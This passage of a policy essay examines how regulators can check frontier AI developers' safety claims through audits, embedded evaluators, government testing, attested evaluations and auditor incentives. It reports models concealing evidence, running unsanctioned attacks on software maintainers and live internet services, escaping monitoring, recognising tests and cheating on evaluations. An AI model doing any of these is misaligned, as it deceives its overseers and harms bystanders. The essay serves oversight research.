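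They very loosely estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The invented developer stood to lose €500 million from a delayed release, so none of these sums would be a serious obstacle. A lack of know-how is a bigger obstacle. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

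These levels describe how much a reader can conclude from an audit. A separate standard, AEF-1, covers the terms on which an evaluator should agree to work. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It addresses the evaluator's independence and access, and what the evaluator tells readers about both. The forum is an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, also works for the evaluator Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Stosz and staff of METR and Apollo Research also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the people proposing these standards include some who would do the audits.

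Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation and also worries that a harsh report would mean no further invitations. That worry is harder to address through rule changes than the job offer, because a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can refuse them next time.

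A minimum standard can still help a regulator by giving it a list of contract terms to ask about. Outsiders often can't see those terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) assesses evaluation projects using AEF-1, but it relies on outward signs of access and independence because the contracts were secret.

### What access adds

In the earlier example, when penalties stopped every lie, 72 developers made the monitoring claim and 12 of them were mistaken, so the claim was true with a probability of 0.83. If an auditor examines all 72 claims and passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, then on average 54 true claims and 2.4 false ones pass. A clean audit therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.83 to 54/(54 + 2.4), or 0.96.

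An equally skilled and honest auditor is much less likely to spot a problem if it sees only the logs and tests that the developer selects. If it now passes 80% of the false claims, or 9.6 of the 12, the probability that a claim it passes is true is 54/(54 + 9.6), or 0.85, which is hardly better than with no audit.

All this assumes that the auditor's errors are independent of the developer's. The 12 mistaken developers all passed their own tests, so those tests missed their problems. An auditor who repeated the tests would probably miss them too. The audit would then pass false claims as often as true ones, and the probability would stay at 0.83 however much the audit cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, lists independence of method among the benefits of outside assessment. For the monitoring claim, an independent method would mean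 testing for kinds of overstepping that the developer's testers never thought of.

A failed audit is weaker evidence that a claim is false than it sounds. In the version with good access, the auditor fails 9.6 of the 12 false claims but also six of the 60 true ones, so about 38% of the developers that fail have monitoring that works as described. A regulator could reasonably respond to a failure by pausing the release and asking for a second audit, but it shouldn't conclude that the company lied.

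The level of assurance matters most when developers lie. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels can detect mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. Without penalties, the 28 developers that know about their problem would also make the claim. An auditor that passes 20% of the mistaken claims but 80% of the lies would then raise the regulator's belief from 0.6 to only about 0.69. An auditor with enough access to pass only 20% of both would raise it to 0.87. As long as audits stay at the lower levels, a regulator also needs penalties to keep liars from applying.

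The 20% is an invented figure and may be generous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex. She was referring to systems of several agents working together, which the monitoring has to watch.

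Testing a model before its release doesn't give evaluators the access that the better figure requires. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it lets outside teams apply their own methods. But when METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it said that if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have improved or they might have learned to hide from the monitoring. OpenAI had reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said that evaluators couldn't tell the two explanations apart in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

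### Two investigations at OpenAI

Outsiders got some of that access in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigated what the agents had done. They had only two days on site at first, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read in that time. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also said there were no good approaches yet for understanding what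 many AI systems are doing when they work together.

An auditor of the monitoring claim would face the same difficulty, since nobody can read a year of agent logs by hand. The auditor could use AI to read them, but if the developer monitors with a similar model, both may miss the same attempts. Having people read a sample of the logs would help reveal this, but six days is not long enough to read a large one.

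METR and Redwood also ran a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reported in October that each sent one researcher. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored.

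An outsider testing only the model probably could not have discovered that. In the invented safety case, this would be a flaw in the sub-claim that the log covers everything, and the 990 flagged attempts would not have revealed it. Two people found it in three weeks, so useful access does not require a large team.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let the company redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions, although they expected more transparency in future. Companies have reasons to be cautious. A detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker, and companies fear visiting evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

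OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. A regulator that read the summary in October had outside evidence of past gaps in the monitoring, but only the company's word that they had been closed. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the exercise, and the evaluators assessed it only as it stood up to 21 July. A second visit to check the repairs would have added little work to the pilot.

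### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that neither pledge settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. However, Amodei promised evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

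Within a week, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter separate from AEF-1. The signatories asked for evaluators that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, access and terms of work. They also asked each company to admit several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ.

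Anthropic has since worked with METR on particular assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. METR probably began it before the pledge, since it came so soon afterwards. In November METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Neither appears to be the standing presence inside the company that Amodei described, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published terms for such an arrangement.

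OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors and announced the agreements on 16 November, the day California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that access would let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

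Each assessor has a different job. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

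The table below compares the terms, using Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, METR's policy on payment, the accounts by Mowshowitz and Mother Jones, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A dash marks a term not found in any of these sources.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
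| Length | Four months, with a team of six | — | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for 2027 | — |
| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
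| Staff interviews | Pre-approved staff; Apollo can ask for others | — | Pre-approved researchers who can provide context | — |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
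| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy for such work | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Who receives the full report | — | — | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | —; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's terms are the easiest to judge, because it published them in some detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, so readers can compare them with a published minimum.

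The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits what the public can learn about the monitoring claim, because a developer's internal agents may well run on models it hasn't released. The board committee will receive the complete findings, but a regulator that reads only the public report could learn nothing from Transluce about those models, even if the findings were alarming.

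Apollo's assessment comes closest to addressing the monitoring claim. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is very hard to establish. If Apollo read a random sample of 3,000 agent sessions and found no attempts, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains one. A million sessions could still include almost 1,000 attempts. Even that conclusion requires Apollo to draw the sample itself, because a file of flagged behaviour would omit any attempts the monitoring missed.

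Apollo had four months, six people and some staff interviews, so its work resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1. Transluce's six weeks of work looks more like AAL-1, though it included some of the internal documents that belong to AAL-2. Goodfire's work doesn't really fit the scale because it is closer to expert help for OpenAI than to an audit. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as a check on the company's claims.

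### What employees tell the evaluators

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI vouches for it in a formal statement (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

In the invented example, an engineer might tell an evaluator that the monitoring was off for one group of agents throughout July. The evaluator could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If the July logs no longer existed, the evaluator would have to ask the developer for an attestation, and could publish the engineer's account if the developer confirmed it. If the developer declined, the evaluator couldn't publish what the engineer had said, but it could tell readers that the developer had refused its request for an attestation and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

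There are good reasons for such a rule. Engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a casual remark in a published report could look like an official admission. Attested facts are also better evidence than remarks, because a company that vouches for something false may face penalties. The rule also makes evaluators look for records before they publish, which careful evaluators would want to do anyway.

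Outside review works least well for facts that exist only in people's heads. Staff may know that everyone ignores a certain alert, or that a manager discouraged a test, even if no record shows it. The company decides whether the public hears about such facts. A refusal to disclose them could be a warning sign, but not if the company's lawyers turn down most requests as a precaution.

Asking for an attestation also lets the company know that somebody has talked. If OpenAI has approved only a few people for interviews, it may easily work out who. Employees who watched OpenAI dismiss three colleagues in a dispute over information sharing might prefer to say nothing. The agreement could reduce this risk by letting evaluators submit questions in batches that mix those based on what staff told them with those based on their own findings.

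### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several researchers think the November agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

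Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said that embedded auditing achieves its aims only if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine.

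Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the four organisations good picks, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a bigger omission than Slack. Three of the four will study how models behave or how well OpenAI tests them, and Goodfire will help with training. If OpenAI promised to pause a training run and then quietly continued it, the four organisations would probably discover this only by accident.

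METR's part is narrower than it wanted. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and said that independent experimenters should ideally have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. It also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than the proposal.

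OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learned. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request company statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

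The reply is partly right. Nobody had run a programme like this on a large scale, and giving dozens of outsiders an employee's access on the first day would be a real security risk. No binding standard existed, but OpenAI had the forum's open letter from September and METR's proposal from October, and it chose narrower terms than METR's. Altman had also promised employee-like access when there were even fewer standards, so the lack of standards can't explain why the company later offered less.

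OpenAI and METR recently stress-tested the company's monitoring and have preliminarily agreed to a second, broader exercise, which would be the most direct test of the monitoring claim. It still depends on their agreeing on what METR may examine. A good result would be strong evidence if METR can draw its own sample of logs and run unannounced tests of the monitoring, but it would add little to OpenAI's own claims if OpenAI picked the logs.

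## Government testing and technical proof

A government institute can test a developer's models without depending on the developer for income, and it may know more than a private evaluator about weapons and state-backed hacking. Alternatively, the test can run on a protected processor that signs a record of which model it ran and how the model scored. Either way, the regulator relies less on the developer's word than it does with a safety case.

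### How the British and American institutes test models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with hacking may still be very good at it, and testers can't measure how good while it refuses.

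Some developers give the institutes much more than a copy of the model. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, the company gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models without certain guardrails, its internal policy on misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off parts of the system so that AISI could attack the rest separately. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. CAISI found a way to take over the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

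AISI says this work has two purposes, to help developers strengthen their systems and to help governments understand the risks. The work served the first purpose by making the products safer. But OpenAI's account is mostly a list of faults it has repaired, and a regulator can't tell from it how many remain.

AISI also publishes its own test results. It uses 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with simulated company networks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert tasks and completed a 32-step network intrusion in two of ten attempts. Even one success shows that the model can complete the intrusion, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would succeed, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

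In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. Such attacks are close to the test a regulator would want for the monitoring claim, although AISI said open problems remained.

The American institute, CAISI, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework on 3 August, but Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according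 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

CAISSI's partners can still publish. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the institute. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

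Officials in Washington may have learned a great deal from the unpublished evaluations. But a state attorney general or a hospital that buys AI services can use those evaluations only by assuming that CAISI would have disclosed anything alarming.

### A result that OpenAI's own tests had not suggested

On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

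In OpenAI's own figures, Astra had appeared better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, describes an OpenAI simulation that recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Both results can be right, because a model may overstep less often across tens of thousands of tasks and still be more likely to attack bystanders in one kind of hacking test. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

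OpenAI said nothing false, but anyone who had seen only its total would have been too reassured. AISI's independent method allowed a more accurate conclusion, and could do the same in an audit of the monitoring claim.

AISI also discovered by accident that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. It catalogued 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers, meant to prevent misuse, were disabled. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. In its technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm, but that it can't be sure how far the model recognised that its targets were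 real people.

Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. This limits what the incident implies for ordinary customers, but it has much less effect on what the incident implies for the monitoring claim, because a developer's internal agents may also run without the safeguards that customers get. A government test is no safer than the government's own containment, and this incident exposed outsiders to a risk they had not agreed to.

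### Voluntary access and the European Commission's powers

A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can decline to send it the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to outside evaluators, and that only legal mandates would change this. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI itself has asked the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI.

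The European Commission can already demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is insufficient for judging whether the provider complies with the law, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. A provider that refuses risks the fines described earlier. The Act only recommends that developers bring in private evaluators, NPR notes, but the Commission has the right to test models without developers' agreement.

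These powers may not cover the agents in the invented example. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer whose internal agents run on an unreleased model could argue that the Commission has no right to examine them yet. The argument is much weaker if the agents run on a model already on sale in Europe.

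Compulsion may also produce less access than voluntary cooperation. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI and met its staff roughly every week, while a company under a legal order might hand over only what the order lists. But a regulator can make a legal request even when a developer least wants to answer, which is when a voluntary partner would be most likely to stop cooperating. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, too short a time to judge how hard it will press a developer that resists.

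### An attested evaluation, step by step

Government tests still require the public to trust the officials who run them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Cryptography can replace some of that faith with a record that anyone can check.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this when the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal its questions. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It also uses hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. A hash works as a file's fingerprint because any change to the file changes the hash.

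A test of the monitoring claim might go as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test, which consists of a program and a set of 1,000 staged attempts.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a measurement of that software with a secret key that nobody can extract, so both sides can check what is running before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts its model and monitoring software and sends them to the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test. Neither can read the other's files.
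4. The enclave calculates the fingerprints, runs the test and produces one result, such as 990 attempts flagged.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the fingerprints to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

If the developer later claims 995, or swaps in a different model and cites the old score, anyone who checks the log can see the mismatch. The regulator can believe the 990 without trusting the developer or the auditor, but it does need to trust the chip's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on several makers' chips would make the result harder to fake, since an attacker would have to break all of them, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model.

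Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and used a Llama model with eight billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. They reduced the model's numerical precision so that it would fit, then ran it on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar unprotected processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The attested run was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the normal way of running a model, mostly because it used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. The researchers expect an enclave on a suitable graphics chip to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected run.

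Even at the prototype's prices, the 1,000 staged attempts would cost $5,800 if each used 100,000 tokens, a trivial amount for a large developer. But at the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, they would take one machine about 630 days, or 100 machines about a week.

Adding memory was harder, because when the paper came out, protected graphics chips couldn't be combined to run a model too big for one of them. A developer could attest a reduced copy instead, but the protocol can prove only that the copy came from the full model, not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the reduced model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the full-precision version.

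### What the signature leaves open

The signature proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. If the 1,000 staged attempts are all clumsy, the signature certifies a good score on an easy test. The regulator has to judge the quality of the test by other means.

The developer might also use a different model from the one it submitted. Schnabl and colleagues propose a way for customers to check this. A customer can hold each conversation inside an enclave that first checks the model's fingerprint against the log, and every reply carries a signature linking it to the tested model. A regulator could require the same for internal agents, but the developer would have to run all of them in enclaves, which is currently a heavy burden for frontier models. The regulator would also see signatures only from the agents that the developer did run in enclaves.

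Valid signatures, however many there are, also can't rule out a second model running on machines that the regulator doesn't know about. The log in the safety case has the same gap. To close this gap, somebody has to count the machines, for example by inspecting data centres or comparing the developer's electricity and cloud bills with the sessions it has signed.

A developer could also test ten slightly different versions and show the regulator only the one that passed. The regulator would see this in the log if the rules required the developer to record every run.

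### Models that recognise a test

Official tests and attested tests share a weakness, because both observe a model while it is being tested, and the model may be able to tell. In 2026, AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Although AISI had taken countermeasures beforehand, the agent identified it by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

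Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of evaluations.

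If an agent oversteps its scope in 2% of ordinary sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see it overstep in 0.2% of test sessions, or about two in 1,000 instead of 20. Running 10,000 sessions would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

An agent that recognises a test can also distort the 99% figure. Testers often have to stage attempts by asking an agent to try to get past the monitoring. If the agent realises that this is an exercise and holds back its best methods, the monitoring will flag 990 weak attempts. The developer would report the figure honestly, the enclave would sign it and an official who reran the test would get the same result. A pass would then leave the probability that the claim is true at 0.83, as it does when an auditor repeats the developer's own tests.

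A regulator has to consider the model's conduct separately from the company's. It has even less reason to trust the model than the company, since the grounds for believing people (a reputation to protect, a conscience, fear of a fine) may not apply to a model at all.

### Can good behaviour prove that a hidden aim is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of this kind of testing can support some claims laws now call for. A model that hides an aim during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. In the terms used earlier, if both kinds of model always pass, a pass leaves a regulator's starting probability of 0.6 unchanged.

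The paper considers testing sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to check limits on bias, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objectives and isn't deceptive. It reviews 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and looks most closely at seven. For each of the seven, it finds that independent evaluators with their usual access could not check everything the instrument calls for. It rates California's SB 53 among the worst, but acknowledges that such ratings are partly a matter of judgement.

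They propose looking inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive, but deception may be rare in practice. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An investigator could use such a probe to decide what to read, but not to prove deception.

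Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial that would combine probes with attestation. Inside an enclave, an independent verifier would check three kinds of internal evidence against minimum scores set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the check failed. Computing might be limited to one day on a single high-end graphics chip. They think the simpler parts are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but say current enclaves would add prohibitive overhead for models above about 400 billion.

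Some researchers still see value in testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who is doubtful about how far test results generalise, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models aren't gaming their tasks for very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. The July incident gives this view some support, since ordinary tests caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, but it can't show how often models misbehave unnoticed.

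Others compare AI with aviation, where regulators accept probabilities instead of proof. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

Internal evidence may also be no more reliable than behavioural evidence. A developer could train a model so that probes of its internals look reassuring, and several recent studies found that more ambitious methods of reading a model's internals did worse than simple ones. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They say that if the trial can't produce reproducible results, governments should ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

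Research on AI control, which designs safeguards to work even if the model is hostile, offers the most useful reply on the monitoring claim. A regulator that knew the monitoring would catch 99% of a hostile agent's attempts wouldn't need to know what the agent wanted. Seth and Sankarapu accept that whether monitoring works is a different question from whether a model has hidden aims, and it is easier to test. Testers still need attempts as good as the agent's best. They can write some themselves or use another model to devise them, so they don't have to rely on the agent to try its hardest. Those attempts may not be good enough, particularly if the agents inside the company are more capable than the people and models testing them.

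## Who checks the auditors and regulators

A regulator that accepts an audit of the monitoring claim relies on the auditor's word for the 99% figure instead of the developer's. In the earlier example, a clean audit raised the probability that the claim is true to 0.96, but that assumed the auditor was competent and reported what it found. An auditor that hopes to keep the developer's business may not report everything it finds, so someone has to check the auditor.

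### Guardians who need guarding

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, by the sociologist Shapiro (1987), starts with people who depend on agents they can't watch. A bank's depositors don't know its staff and can't inspect its books, and most wouldn't understand them. They can't protect themselves by dealing only with friends or by writing a detailed contract, so they depend on what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, such as licensing bodies, inspectors, auditors and insurers.

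Guardians are also agents who have to be trusted. A bank's auditor, like the bank itself, knows more than the depositors and works out of their sight. It can lie, take bribes or be bad at its job. When a guardian fails, people usually appoint another to watch it, and the new one can fail in the same ways. Shapiro describes a spiral in which people respond to failures of trust by trusting more strangers.

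Each new layer also creates openings for abuse. Some swindlers try to get inspected, hoping for a careless or corrupt inspector, because a pass attracts customers. Customers who see the certificate stop checking for themselves. Auditors paid by the firms they examine usually lose the client if they give a bad report. Shapiro notes that a single client may provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue.

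Her paper is better evidence of the opportunities for abuse than of how often people take them. She admits to generalizing broadly, and asks why people so rarely exploit the many opportunities they have.

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that when auditors find it hard to examine the thing people care about, they examine the organisation's system for controlling it instead. They check that a policy exists, that managers sign it off and that somebody keeps records. Organisations respond by producing whatever the auditors can check.

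A developer whose monitoring caught only 95% of attempts could pass such an audit. It would need a written procedure for reviewing alerts, minutes of meetings and training records, and engineers might spend time preparing these that they could have spent looking for missed attempts. An auditor still needs records to discover that 20 agents are missing from the log. Power's criticism is most serious where nobody can measure the outcome. Staged attempts can measure, at least roughly, the share of attempts that monitoring catches, so an auditor would have little excuse for looking only at paperwork.

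### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

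Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

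Out of 100 plants under the old system, 41 complied with the particulate limit and 93 passed their audits. If every reported failure was genuine, a pass raised the probability that a plant complied only from 0.41 to 0.44 (41/93), so the regulator learned almost nothing from these audits. Cutting the 52 false passes by 80% would leave about ten and raise the probability that a passing plant complied to about 0.80.

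The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checks had the largest effect. AI audits are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but someone re-checking an audit of the monitoring claim needs the developer to open its logs again. Still, auditors reported more honestly when they no longer lost clients for doing so, and because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system, it is hard to attribute the difference to the auditors' characters.

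### Enron and the 737 MAX

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Andersen had the access and expertise to object, but its financial dependence on Enron kept it from doing so.

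After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. KPMG hired people from the board and cheated on inspections by using leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating on training exams. The case is another turn in Shapiro's spiral because the new inspections themselves needed policing, although investigators did catch the cheating.

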